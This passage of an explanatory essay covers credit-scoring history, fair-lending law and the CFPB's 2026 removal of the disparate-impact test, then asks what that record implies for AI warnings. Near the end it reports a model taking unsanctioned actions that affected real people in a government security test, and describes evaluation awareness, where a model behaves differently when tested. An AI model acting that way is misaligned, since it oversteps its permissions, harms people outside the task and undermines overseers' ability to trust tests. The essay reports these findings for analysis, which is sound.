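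The attorney general faulted people as well as the model, alleging that Earnest had not tested its models adequately for disparate impact, had trained them on its underwriters' discretionary decisions, and had sent some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal. Earnest also had a rule that automatically rejected certain applicants because of their immigration status. Congress had heard about blanket rules like this in 1975, and software merely applied this one faster. Earnest settled, agreeing to test its models and keep records of how it used them, so no court examined the allegations.

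### Explaining a refusal

The first and last of these cases both involved inadequate explanations. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or offer to provide them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. In 1979 the Federal Reserve's advisory council wanted to let lenders with scorecards give "judgmental reasons" instead, but the regulators' official commentary requires reasons based on the factors actually scored.

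Even with a simple scorecard, the lender has some choice in how it picks the reasons. The commentary describes two methods. The lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for people who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with the average for all applicants. In both cases, the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The table uses invented averages to apply both methods to the applicant from The Example Bank who scored 53 when the cut-off was 70.

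| Characteristic | Applicant's points | Average just above the cut-off | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years at address | 38 | 36 | 37 |
| Bank account | 28 | 24 | 27 |
| Finance company | 0 | 15 | 14 |
| Worst credit-bureau rating | −13 | −4 | 7 |
| Total | 53 | 71 | 85 |

The first method gives the finance-company account as the main reason, because the applicant scored 15 points lower on it than people who barely passed. The second method gives the derogatory credit report, at 20 points. Both reasons are true, and a lender can list both, but their order may affect what the applicant tries to fix first.

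Credit bureau scores come with similar explanations. Freddie Mac's statement in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco series notes that Fair Isaac supplied up to four reason codes with each score, in order of importance. One example was "amount owed on accounts is too high".

The method becomes harder to apply when a model combines factors instead of adding up points. Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk of default for most people, including those with only a new job or only a large card balance, but 15% for people with both. If the lender starts with a typical applicant and adds the new job first, the job seems to contribute nothing and the balance all 10 percentage points. In the opposite order, the job seems to contribute all 10. A common solution, called Shapley values, averages over every possible order and assigns 5 points to each factor. That is a reasonable way to divide the increase,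 but an applicant could not tell from it that paying off the card would remove all 10 points.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) advised lenders in 2022 that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving specific reasons for denying credit. That duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, and the Bureau's 2026 rule left it in place. An accurate notice of the reasons can help someone correct a mistaken record or pay down a debt. The notice alone cannot reveal discrimination, because it explains one person's refusal without showing how the same factor affected other applicants. Cherry, for example, could know that Amoco had used her ZIP code and still be unable to show whom the practice hurt.

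### Why the CFPB removed the effects test

The 2026 rule removed the part of Regulation B that had let applicants like Cherry challenge a lending factor because of its unequal effects. Lenders still may not choose or apply a neutral-looking factor as a proxy to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. The Bureau holds that a factor used without that intention does not violate the Act, however unequal its effects. Cherry would now need evidence that Amoco had used ZIP codes to exclude Black applicants.

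The CFPB based its decision mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and if that reading fits the law's purpose. Laws on employment and housing contain phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable". The Equal Credit Opportunity Act only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and the other listed traits, and the CFPB read that phrase as describing a lender's motive. It concluded that the 1976 committee reports, the original source of the effects test, could not make up for the lack of wording about consequences in the Act itself.

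Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Consumer groups pointed out that the Supreme Court had used the words "on the basis of" when it first recognized disparate impact in *Griggs*, three years before Congress passed the Act. The National Consumer Law Center repeats this argument in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) and adds that Congress amended the Act many times without rejecting disparate impact.

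The hardest precedent for the Bureau to answer is the section of the Fair Housing Act on mortgage lending. Like the credit law, its main prohibition doesn't mention effects, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The Bureau responded that the same section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race and similar traits, which would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. The credit law has no such exemption. The difference is real, but the Bureau concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after the original section.

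Opponents also cited a provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. They argued that some violations must therefore be unintentional. The Bureau replied that the provision could refer to degrees of intent, such as whether a violation was deliberate or reckless.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from June, supports the Bureau's reading. It also notes that the office advised the Bureau in 2018 that the opposite reading was reasonable. At that time, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so judges must now find the best reading themselves and need not accept the Bureau's.

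The legal argument reflects a disagreement about what lenders do to avoid liability. Suppose a lender has two equally accurate models and picks the one that approves more Black applicants. Supporters of the effects test think this removes a needless barrier, while the CFPB sees a risk that the lender is making decisions because of race, which the Act and possibly the Constitution forbid. The CFPB also worried that the test could discourage lenders from using AI to expand access to credit. The campaign group Free Press argues in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that AI makes the test more necessary, because most models that produce discriminatory results were not designed to do so. The cases above support that last point, since the disputed variables at Amoco and Earnest were there to predict default and could have a racial effect without anyone intending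 it.

### The lawsuits and the laws that remain

The FTC followed the Bureau on August 7 with its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, in which it promised to keep pursuing intentional discrimination but no other kind. The FTC also agreed to relax some obligations that companies had accepted in earlier settlements based on statistical evidence.

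Opponents had already gone to court in May, when the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) opened a case in Washington. Two of the Alliance's fellow plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are private companies. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes BLDS as a provider of statistical analysis to lenders and others, and SolasAI as a software developer. Such companies could lose customers if lenders stop testing for disparate impact. The plaintiffs argue that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the Bureau allowed too little time for comments and analyzed the costs badly.

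The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second case in Massachusetts federal court on October 29. Rouzer reports that they are challenging all three of the rule's main changes. The Bureau removed the effects test, narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and barred for-profit lenders from basing special-purpose credit programs on race, color, national origin or sex. The last change closes the legal route that Cuomo had recommended for lending to women. By early December 2026, neither court appeared to have ruled on whether the rule was valid.

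Applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act. For credit cards, car loans and student loans, they depend mostly on state law. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws, and reports that Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. A case like Earnest's therefore remains possible in Massachusetts, but applicants elsewhere may have nowhere to bring the same complaint.

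### Evidence that lenders may stop collecting

The CFPB expects lenders to spend less on testing their models for disparate impact, documenting the business need for their policies and looking for alternatives. Less of this work also means less evidence. Outside mortgage lending, the public has usually learned about unequal effects only when an agency obtained a lender's data and estimated race from names and addresses. The FTC criticizes that method for its high error rates among minorities. Such errors justify caution about any single estimate, but they can hide a gap as well as exaggerate one, as happened with VantageScore.

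Some testing will continue. Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advises lenders, told its clients to keep monitoring their models because lenders could still face state and private lawsuits. Statistics can also help prove intentional discrimination, though the Bureau declined to say how much they would prove on their own. A lender that operates only where state law is weak and makes no mortgages has much less reason to pay for tests whose results might be used against it.

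Better data on small businesses will also take years. In 2010, Congress ordered lenders to collect information on small-business loan applications, but under a separate 2026 CFPB rule they do not have to comply until January 1, 2028.

During the dispute over the effects test, one commenter suggested using past settlements to estimate how much consumers would lose without it. The CFPB refused because settlements represent an unknown share of all possible cases and lenders often settle without admitting anything. The objection is sound, but it meant that the Bureau removed the test without an estimate of how much discrimination the test had prevented.

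## Which predictions came true

Grading the early predictions about credit scoring requires restating each one as a claim that later evidence could have contradicted. "Credit scoring will be unfair" is too vague, because a single case of unfair treatment would make it true. It also helps to judge four parts of each claim separately, since a forecaster can be right about what will happen and wrong about why.

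Direction is whether the predicted change happened, and mechanism is whether it happened for the reason the forecaster gave. Size is whether the change was as large as forecast. Few people gave a figure, so the only guide to the forecast size is usually strong wording, such as "alone" or "end". Timing is whether the change came by the forecaster's date or, if there was none, within ten years. Ten years is arbitrary, but without a limit a forecaster could always say the change was still to come. "Unknown" means that the forecast was too vague to test, that nobody collected the evidence, or that a new law changed the conditions before the forecast could be tested.

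Critics made the first seven predictions in the table, and defenders made the last five.

| Prediction | Direction | Mechanism | Size | Timing | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas without race will still rank minority applicants lower, because other variables stand in for it | Yes | No | Unknown | Unknown | Large gaps in scores, but refitting a model to white people alone hardly changed it |
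| Without a law, lenders will keep shutting out older people and creditworthy women | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | More couples bought homes once lenders counted wives' full wages; nothing comparable for older people |
| Applicants whom a formula refuses will not learn the real reason | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Yes | Montgomery Ward's notices |
| Scorecards fitted to old loans will carry past discrimination forward | Yes | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Thin files, but no repayment records for people whom lenders refused |
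| Lenders that rely on scores will exclude people without credit records | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | 18.5% of adults had no score in 2010 |
| Cut-offs will turn away many minority applicants who would have repaid | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Most people just below a cut-off would repay |
| Low scores will push minority borrowers into subprime loans | Yes | Partly | Unknown | Yes | Brokers also steered people whose scores qualified them for better loans |
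| Competition alone will end lenders' bias | Unknown | Partly | No | No | Bias survived competition and a law together |
| Banning variables such as age and marital status will wreck lending decisions | Yes | Partly | No | No | Nevin and Churchill's small loss of accuracy |
| Scoring without race will end the gaps between groups | Partly | Partly | No | No | Unexplained gaps shrank, but a 9-point gap in refusals remained |
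| Automation will widen access | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Freddie Mac accepted more people, partly by taking more risk |
| Formulas will treat applicants more consistently than people do | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Underwriters who overrode the software added to racial gaps |

Eight of the twelve predictions were right about direction, three were right about mechanism, and none was fully right about size. These totals are not success rates, because several of the predictions overlap and small changes in wording would change the grades. For example, the claim that scoring would end group gaps is stronger than anything in Fair Isaac's pamphlet of about 2003, which said only that scores made decisions fairer. A prediction that scoring would narrow the unexplained gaps would have earned a better grade, although tougher enforcement may have caused much of the narrowing.

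Critics have no failures in the size column because they gave no figures to check. Defenders were easier to prove wrong when they made absolute claims. William Fair came closer than most to a testable forecast when he said that bad accounts per hundred borrowers would rise as lenders removed variables, but he did not say by how much or by when.

A mistaken account of the mechanism can lead to the wrong remedy. If credit-bureau scores worked by detecting race, regulators could narrow the gap by banning the variables that revealed it. The Federal Reserve's refitted models suggest that such a ban would achieve little, but that better records for people with thin files might help. Lenders' own scorecards, such as the one with ZIP codes in Cherry's case, may have worked differently, but nobody has the data to check. Similarly, more accurate scores would not have stopped a broker from selling an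 expensive loan to someone who qualified for a cheaper one.

The prediction about unexplained refusals came only partly true, because explanations worked quite well when lenders gave them. In November 1977 the Federal Reserve Board asked eight large creditors how customers were using their new rights. Many rejected applicants who learned the reason sent in more information, and the creditors then approved a high proportion of them. Explaining a refusal cost between 22 cents and $5.25 per account. Eight large creditors don't represent the whole industry, but their answers support the Office of Consumer Affairs' hope that explanations would do some good.

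### The same evidence, a different verdict

Some grades depend on the standard of comparison, even when everyone accepts the same evidence.

| Claim | True by this standard | False by this standard |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scores are too harsh on Black applicants | Share of good borrowers refused | Default rates among people with the same score |
| Automation helped borrowers | Number of loans approved | Number of subprime borrowers who kept their homes |
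| Scoring made mortgage lending fairer | Loan officers in 1990 | Equal refusal rates |
| Formulas carry old discrimination forward | Equal chances to build a credit record | Equal treatment of people with the same record |

The Apple Card dispute centered on credit history, because a wife may have little of her own when family accounts are in her husband's name. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act had given married people a right to separate credit histories to address this problem, but at the eight creditors that the Federal Reserve questioned, only about 11% of customers asked for one.

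Whether a prediction seems to have come true can depend on the choice of average. *Gender Differences in Credit Card Limits* (Blascak and Tranfaglia, 2023) compared men and women who had applied for a mortgage on their own. Men's total card limits were about $1,300 higher on average, mainly because of a large gap among people with the highest limits. At the median and below, women's limits were $100 to $300 higher. The mean therefore supports the prediction that women would get less credit, although someone who expected equal treatment of typical borrowers could cite the median.

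### Warnings that led to a law

In 1974 supporters of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act warned that lenders would go on refusing creditworthy women unless Congress acted. Congress passed the law, so their prediction was never tested. If women found credit easier to get a few years later, the law may have worked, or the warning may have been wrong because competition was already solving the problem.

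Suppose lenders refused 30% of creditworthy single women in 1974 and 15% in 1980. A researcher can't tell from the lending records alone whether the law caused the drop, because the rate might have fallen to 15% without it. Estimating the law's effect requires a comparison with similar people whom the law did not reach, or reached later.

Card issuers had warned against a complete ban on using age in credit decisions. Their warnings helped persuade Congress to compromise, so the ban never took effect and their predictions could not be tested directly. Evidence on what the ban would have done comes from experiments with old accounts.

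A law can also make a harm more visible while reducing it, so someone who had only the agencies' figures might conclude that discrimination grew after Congress banned it. The Federal Reserve Board reported that the share of Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation examinations with apparent violations of the Act rose from about 27% in fiscal year 1977 to about 51% in 1978, which the agency attributed to better training and examination methods. The Federal Trade Commission heard from more than 11,000 consumers about the Act that year, roughly 4,000 more than the year before.

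Many lenders were still breaking the Act in the years after it took effect, so studies from those years measured its effects under incomplete compliance. From July 1977 to June 1978, examiners found violations at 89% of the national banks they checked, down from 97% in the previous period. At 66% of the banks, they found patterns of substantive violations, most often asking for forbidden information and then considering it.

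### Did the Act widen access to credit?

The earliest evaluations relied on consumers' own reports. For the University of Michigan Survey Research Center's *Survey of Consumer Finances, 1977* (1992), interviewers visited 2,563 households in August and September 1977. Nearly a quarter of respondents reported credit problems or treatment they considered unfair, and they listed 947 problems. Only 43 of these concerned personal characteristics: 26 involved sex or marital status, 8 age, 3 race and 6 other characteristics.

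That low number could mean that the Act was working, that discrimination had never been common, or that people did not recognize it. The Federal Reserve Board gave no comparable figures from before the Act that might have shown which was true. *An Empirical Analysis of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Burns, 1979) also used a nationwide Michigan survey, concentrating on refusals and why people thought they had been refused. But Montgomery Ward had given some applicants inaccurate reasons, which they could only have repeated to an interviewer.

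William Brandt and Robert Shay of Columbia University had a rough earlier benchmark. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *The Regulation of Financial Institutions* (1979), they compared a 1977 survey of 967 households in metropolitan areas with a 1970 survey of 793 households in California. All the households had recently bought something expensive, such as a car or a large appliance. In 1970, minorities, single men and women who headed families thought credit was harder for them to get than for other people in similar circumstances. In 1977, minorities and single men still thought so, but women who headed families no longer did.

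About 12% of the national sample in 1977 thought that a lender had treated them less favorably because of a characteristic such as age, sex or race. After adjusting for income, debts and other differences, Brandt and Shay found that women who headed families were about 7 percentage points more likely than others to report a refusal, and minorities about 10 points more likely. Yet both groups owed about as much as similar households, excluding mortgages, so they had apparently found credit elsewhere, possibly at a higher price. Brandt and Shay concluded that discrimination had probably not limited access to consumer credit much before or after the Act, except perhaps for women who headed families. They thought it may still have cost people money and caused them trouble.

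Carol Greenwald, a visiting professor at Harvard Business School, answered in the same Federal Reserve Bank of Boston volume that people can face discrimination without knowing it. A woman given a card with a $500 limit cannot tell that a similar man would have got more. When Greenwald sent testers to ask about mortgages in a mostly minority neighborhood, a bank officer politely told them that the bank lent only in adjoining communities. But the bank had given an application to a white tester interested in another town that did not adjoin the bank's.

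Greenwald also objected that appliance purchases are weak evidence about mortgages, the main area in which women, minorities and older people had complained. Besides, no federal agency had seriously enforced the Act before 1978. She believed discrimination had fallen since 1970 mainly because attitudes to women had changed, and that the Act had helped change them. Brandt and Shay's comparison cannot separate the Act's effect from that of changing attitudes. They also compared one state with cities across the country.

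Studies of loan records found less evidence of discrimination than the hearings did. Peterson (1981), in *An Investigation of Sex Discrimination in Commercial Banks' Direct Consumer Lending*, examined 30,000 bank loans and found no systematic prejudice against either sex, even before the Act. Elliehausen and Lawrence (1990) also found no widespread discrimination in consumer credit, though the companies they studied may have treated single borrowers and widows worse than others. These results support the 1972 Commission's faith in competition more than the stories told at the hearings did. But Peterson's data covered only loans that banks had made, so they left out women whom banks had refused or discouraged from applying.

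Mortgages were harder to study. The federal housing department, HUD (1980), explained that nobody could test directly for discrimination until states such as California and New York made lenders keep data on rejected applications. Helen Ladd used applications from those two states in 1977 and 1978 and concluded that the Act had helped women more than racial minorities, but she had no data from before the Act. In 1992 Haurin and Kamara compared surveys from 1972–73 and 1982–83 and found that homeownership had risen among both married and single women, after adjusting for household characteristics. However, much else had changed in that decade too. Elliehausen and Durkin had concluded the opposite in 1989, finding little evidence that the Act had "increased credit availability to anyone".

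In *It Takes Two to Borrow*, Bartscher (2020) reviews these studies and objects that Elliehausen and Durkin relied on surveys that were taken several years after the reforms began and addressed questions to husbands by default. Bartscher's own study comes closest to isolating the law's effect. It examines one practice, in which lenders discounted a wife's wages when a couple applied for a mortgage.

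Suppose a husband earns $10,000 a year and a wife earns $6,000, and the lender allows mortgage payments of up to 25% of income. If it counts half of the wife's wages, the couple can pay up to $3,250 a year. If it counts all of them, the limit rises to $4,000. A couple with the same total income, all earned by the husband, could pay $4,000 either way. If the reform mattered, homeownership should have risen more among couples with working wives.

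Bartscher tested this with a survey that followed the same families for years, using data from 1969 to 1985:

effect of the reform = (change among couples with working wives) − (change among other couples)

The difference was 6.5 percentage points. In 1971 about 34.5% of the country's 64.8 million households were couples with a working wife, so the estimate implies that the reform let about 1.4 million couples become homeowners (0.065 × 0.345 × 64.8 million).

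Because other events of the 1970s might also have favored couples with two incomes, Bartscher compared couples with working wives in states that already had their own laws and states that did not. Many states passed such laws between the first congressional hearings in 1972 and October 1975, when the federal Act took effect. The comparison showed an effect of about 5 points. Before the laws, the two groups of states had shown no significant difference. The version published in *The Review of Financial Studies* in 2023 again reports substantial positive effects.

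This design still has weaknesses. States did not choose at random when to pass their laws, and lenders' attitudes may have been changing fastest in the states that acted early. Once the federal Act took effect, every state was covered by a law, so there is a true comparison group for only about three years, and the estimates for later years depend more heavily on statistical assumptions.

Even so, this is good evidence that lenders' discounting of wives' wages kept creditworthy couples from buying homes and that legislation helped. It is also evidence against relying on competition alone. Female employment had been rising since the 1950s, which should have given lenders plenty of reason to drop the discount, yet many still applied it in the early 1970s. But the discount was a loan officer's rule of thumb, and mortgage lenders did not yet use credit scores. None of these evaluations isolates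 the Act's effect on scoring.

### Which warnings people remember

When Representative Sullivan complained about "statistics of loss experience," Congress was considering a law limited to sex and marital status. Hindsight can make her complaint look more like an early warning about algorithms than it was. Cuomo reproduces a Senate committee's list of thirteen ways lenders discriminated, and only one concerned credit scoring systems, which gave different values for sex and marital status. Most of the others were ordinary lending rules, such as making a newly married woman reapply for credit.

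The complaint about scoring systems and Howell Jackson's 2002 testimony about mortgage brokers also described things lenders were already doing. Identifying a hidden harm is valuable but easier than forecasting one, and a list that mixes the two will make the people who gave the warnings look like better forecasters than they were.

Popular accounts also simplify the law's effects. Some women had credit in their own names long before the law passed in 1974, including the single women in Paul Smith's 1964 study. Bartscher notes that in some states, a married woman with no income of her own still could not get credit without her husband's approval after the Act. The National Archives' blog post *Equal Credit Opportunity* nonetheless credits the law with allowing all women to have a credit card in their own name.

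After describing the Act, the teaching website DocsTeach notes that within six years single women were buying a third of all condominiums and a tenth of all homes, but it gives no earlier figures for comparison. Bartscher found that single people borrowed more after the Act, relative to couples in which the wife did not work, but found no accompanying rise in homeownership. The increase in borrowing was similar for single men and single women, which would be unexpected if the main change was the end of discrimination against women.

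Failed warnings are easier to forget than those that came true. For example, few people now have reason to repeat the International Consumer Credit Association's forecast that regulation would drive small creditors out of business "in droves". Suppose witnesses made 40 predictions and half came true. If later writers repeat 16 of the 20 successes but only 4 of the 20 failures, a reader who knows only the repeated predictions will think 80% came true.

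Hearing transcripts help because they preserve what witnesses said before anyone knew the outcome, but they include only people who testified. Fair Isaac did not testify in 1975, so its side of the Household Finance episode comes largely from what Robert Sanderson told Poon many years later. A fairer test would be to list every prediction in one set of hearings and fix the wording and grading rules before checking how any turned out.

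## What this record can and cannot say about warnings on AI

Many early warnings about credit scoring came true, so readers might reasonably take current warnings about AI more seriously. How much more seriously depends on how much they can infer about warnings in general from such a short record, and on how closely AI resembles a credit scorecard.

### How much ten predictions can show

Suppose a record contains ten predictions and six of them came true. The simplest analysis treats each prediction as an independent trial with the same unknown chance *p* of coming true. A person who begins by considering every value of *p* equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior, should then weight each value in proportion to

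*p*⁶(1 − *p*)⁴

The weighted average is (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 58%. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from roughly 31% to 83%, so the same ten results could have come from forecasters who are right one time in three or five times in six.

The predictions about credit scoring were less informative than independent trials would have been, because several depended on the same facts. Thin credit files, for example, helped to confirm both the warning that scoring would exclude people without records and the warning that it would carry past discrimination forward. If the ten predictions were five pairs, and each pair had to succeed or fail together, six successes in ten would count as three in five. The estimate would hardly change, at 4/7 or 57%, but the range would widen to 22–88%.

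The predictions are also not a random sample, and people tend to remember the warnings that came true. This selection can make the estimate too high, whereas overlap between predictions only makes it less certain. Collecting more predictions in the same way would not correct the bias.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

Forecasters call the past cases they use for comparison a reference class. A simple formula shows how much the choice matters:

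estimate = *w* × 7/12 + (1 − *w*) × *b*

Here *w* is the chance that a new warning is of the same kind as the old ones, and *b* is the probability a person would give the warning of coming true without knowing the record. If *w* is 80% and *b* is 40% for a warning that a hiring program will wrongly reject many people from a minority group, the record raises the estimate from 40% to 55%. For a warning that AI will cause a global catastrophe, someone might set *w* at 5% and *b* at 10%, and the record would raise the estimate only to 12%. These inputs are invented, and most of the disagreement about AI is over what they should be.

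Some scholars prefer a very broad class of comparisons for AI. The essay *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares large models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies, many of which transformed societies for good and ill. Credit scoring fits this class, since it helps bureaucracies sort people they don't know. But the class is too broad to give much guidance on whether any particular warning is right.

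The history of credit scoring is a better guide to a new case when the causes of the old outcome would also operate there. Scores stayed unequal largely because they relied on credit records that differed between groups. A hiring program fitted to old personnel files could have the same problem. A program that breaks into computers could be dangerous without any such records, so the history of scoring is a poor guide to it.

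### The case that AI will follow the usual course

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the economy over decades, as those technologies did, with people still in control of it, so "normal" here does not mean unimportant.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from its use. In his slides for it, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method, an AI code editor as a product built on them, and people creating simple apps as early adoption. Organizations then have to adapt, which usually takes longest. Factory owners gained little from electricity for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around it.

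Credit scoring closely followed this pattern. A finance company was using scorecards by 1958, but mortgage lenders did not adopt scoring widely until the 1990s. Even then, Fannie Mae's software at first automated the old manual guidelines, much as early electrified factories kept layouts designed for steam. Many of the worst harms also depended on what people did with the scores. Brokers sold expensive loans because lenders paid them to, and investors bought those loans in bulk.

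If AI harms arise in the same way, regulators will have time to notice and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit damage and recover from it, and they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal. They doubt that a system could do catastrophic harm unless people first gave it a great deal of power, and they expect companies to withhold that power from systems that have not proved reliable in less important work. They also consider the usual concept of "superintelligence" incoherent.

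### The case that AI has no precedent

A scorecard only produces a number when someone enters an application, whereas AI agents carry out long series of actions that nobody has specified in advance. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), one of the company's models took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a British government security test. The result shows that a system can cause harm without anyone asking it to, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the testers had allowed internet access and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off.

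Agents are also harder to test than scorecards. A scorecard gives an applicant the same points whether or not a bank examiner is watching, so analysts can learn how it will behave by running it on old applications. An AI model may recognize that it is being tested and act differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

The greatest difference is that some of the harms people fear from AI would be permanent, and after human extinction nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Researchers did learn about credit scoring from lenders' mistakes, though often very slowly. The Federal Reserve published its comparison of scores by race 33 years after Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. People were harmed in the meantime, but later lenders and legislators could still use the findings.

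The absence of past catastrophes is less reassuring about AI than it may seem. If each of 20 powerful technologies had carried a 14% risk of destroying civilization, there would still have been about a 5% chance of surviving them all (0.86²⁰). Also, only people in a civilization that survived can examine the record, so they would find no such catastrophe in it however high the risk had been.

The dispute is largely about whether a catastrophe could happen before AI is widely adopted. The limits on speed that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply to hospitals, banks and factories, but a developer can use a dangerous model in its own laboratory as soon as training ends. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers some kinds of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through the company's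 own internal use. Slow adoption by the rest of the economy would do little to reduce the risk from internal use.

Another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain some readers' enthusiasm, but it is not evidence against the argument. The lack of a precedent does not make a catastrophe likely either, but it means that any estimate of the likelihood has to rest mostly on evidence about the systems themselves rather than on history.

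### Biased decisions and catastrophes

"AI" covers both software that screens tenants and agents that write and run their own programs. People who discuss whether to trust "AI warnings" in general are therefore combining claims that need different evidence. A legal scholar made a similar distinction in a Jotwell review of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, noting that their argument does not extend to laws against harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

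The credit record is directly relevant to biased decisions about individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that most systems that predict people's behavior to make consequential decisions about them, in criminal justice for example, still use simple statistical methods such as regression. These methods closely resemble credit scorecards. Someone assessing such a system has good reason to expect that removing race from the inputs will leave a gap between groups, and that analysts will know little about how the rejected people would have done.

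The record is less useful for understanding language models that judge applicants. Credit-bureau scores did not appear to work mainly by detecting race, but some language models responded to an applicant's race when auditors disclosed it. A company that replaced a scorecard with a chatbot could therefore bring back a kind of discrimination that the scorecard had avoided.

Most of the credit evidence is irrelevant to warnings of AI catastrophe. A study of mortgage refusals cannot show whether an AI system would resist an attempt to shut it down. But in both fields, outsiders have difficulty checking a company's product. The Federal Reserve's staff could not inspect the workings of commercial credit scores, and AI developers control much of the evidence about their models. This is a reason to doubt any confident estimate of the risk, low or high, but it does not show which estimate is right.

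### Early warnings and false alarms

Wider collections of warnings might give a better estimate than the history of one technology. The best known, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013), covers hazards such as asbestos, mercury, lead in petrol and the collapse of fisheries. The agency describes most of its cases as "false negatives", in which early warnings existed but nobody took preventive action.

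These cases show that warnings often came well before governments acted, but they cannot show how often warnings are right. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 products, 50 are seriously harmful, and scientists warn about 45 of those and 190 of the harmless ones. A historian who studies only the harmful products would find that 90% of them had an early warning, even though only 45 of the 235 warnings, or 19%, were correct.

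The agency looked for false alarms to include in the first volume and found none strong enough, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The second volume has a chapter on false alarms by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner. The agency examined 88 cases in which critics alleged that governments had regulated a risk that turned out not to exist, according to Irish Environment. Hansen and Tickner judged only four to be false alarms. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists had not yet settled the question.

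The 88 cases were alarms that somebody had called false, so 4 in 88 measures how often those complaints were right. A warning that everyone ignored, about a product that proved harmless, would probably never have been listed. BusinessGreen's *Evidence backs greater role for environmental 'precautionary principle'* therefore went further than the evidence when it concluded that scientists' early alarms are rarely false.

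A government may still be right to act on a warning that is probably false. If 19% of warnings are correct, prevention is worthwhile on average when its burden is less than 19% of the harm it would prevent. This argument is strongest for permanent harms, because waiting for proof could mean losing the chance to prevent them. But precautions can also harm people, as William Fair warned about bans on scoring variables.

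### Forecasts over decades and over months

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on how well people predict events at least ten years away, on behalf of a grantmaker that wanted to know how much to rely on such forecasts. He found several reviews of old predictions and commissioned another, but concluded it was hard to learn much from any of them.

Many of the predictions were too vague to grade. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, for example, is hard to grade because a machine might pass an IQ test and be able to do nothing else. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by the same year is much easier to check. Even precise forecasts sometimes couldn't be graded because the necessary statistics were missing.

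Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. If half of someone's predictions came true, that is a good result if they gave each a 50% chance but a terrible one if they gave each 90%. The witnesses at the credit hearings almost never gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration, which is whether things given a 70% chance, for example, happen about 70% of the time.

Muehlhauser also objects that a successful forecast may have been easy to make. Researchers can check this by comparing the forecast with a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend. In the 1990s, for example, someone who expected consumer credit to keep growing could have predicted wider access to it without knowing anything about automated underwriting.

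The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran studies that avoided many of these problems, but over shorter periods. His experts' accuracy declined toward chance on questions about events three to five years ahead, though less sharply than Muehlhauser had expected. Most questions in a later forecasting tournament concerned the next one to six months. These studies provide little evidence about predictions like those of 1975, which took decades to test.

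Forecasts about recent AI progress could be checked sooner. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. The table gives some of the results. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
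|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving an important open mathematics problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | Hundreds solved by October 2026 |
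| Large effects on GDP and employment (most forecasters) | Not yet | Not yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

These results partly support both sides of the argument about precedent. AI's abilities improved much faster than most people expected, which weakens any reassurance based on the slow progress of earlier technologies. But its economy-wide effects were as small as most forecasters had predicted, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that use lags behind invention.

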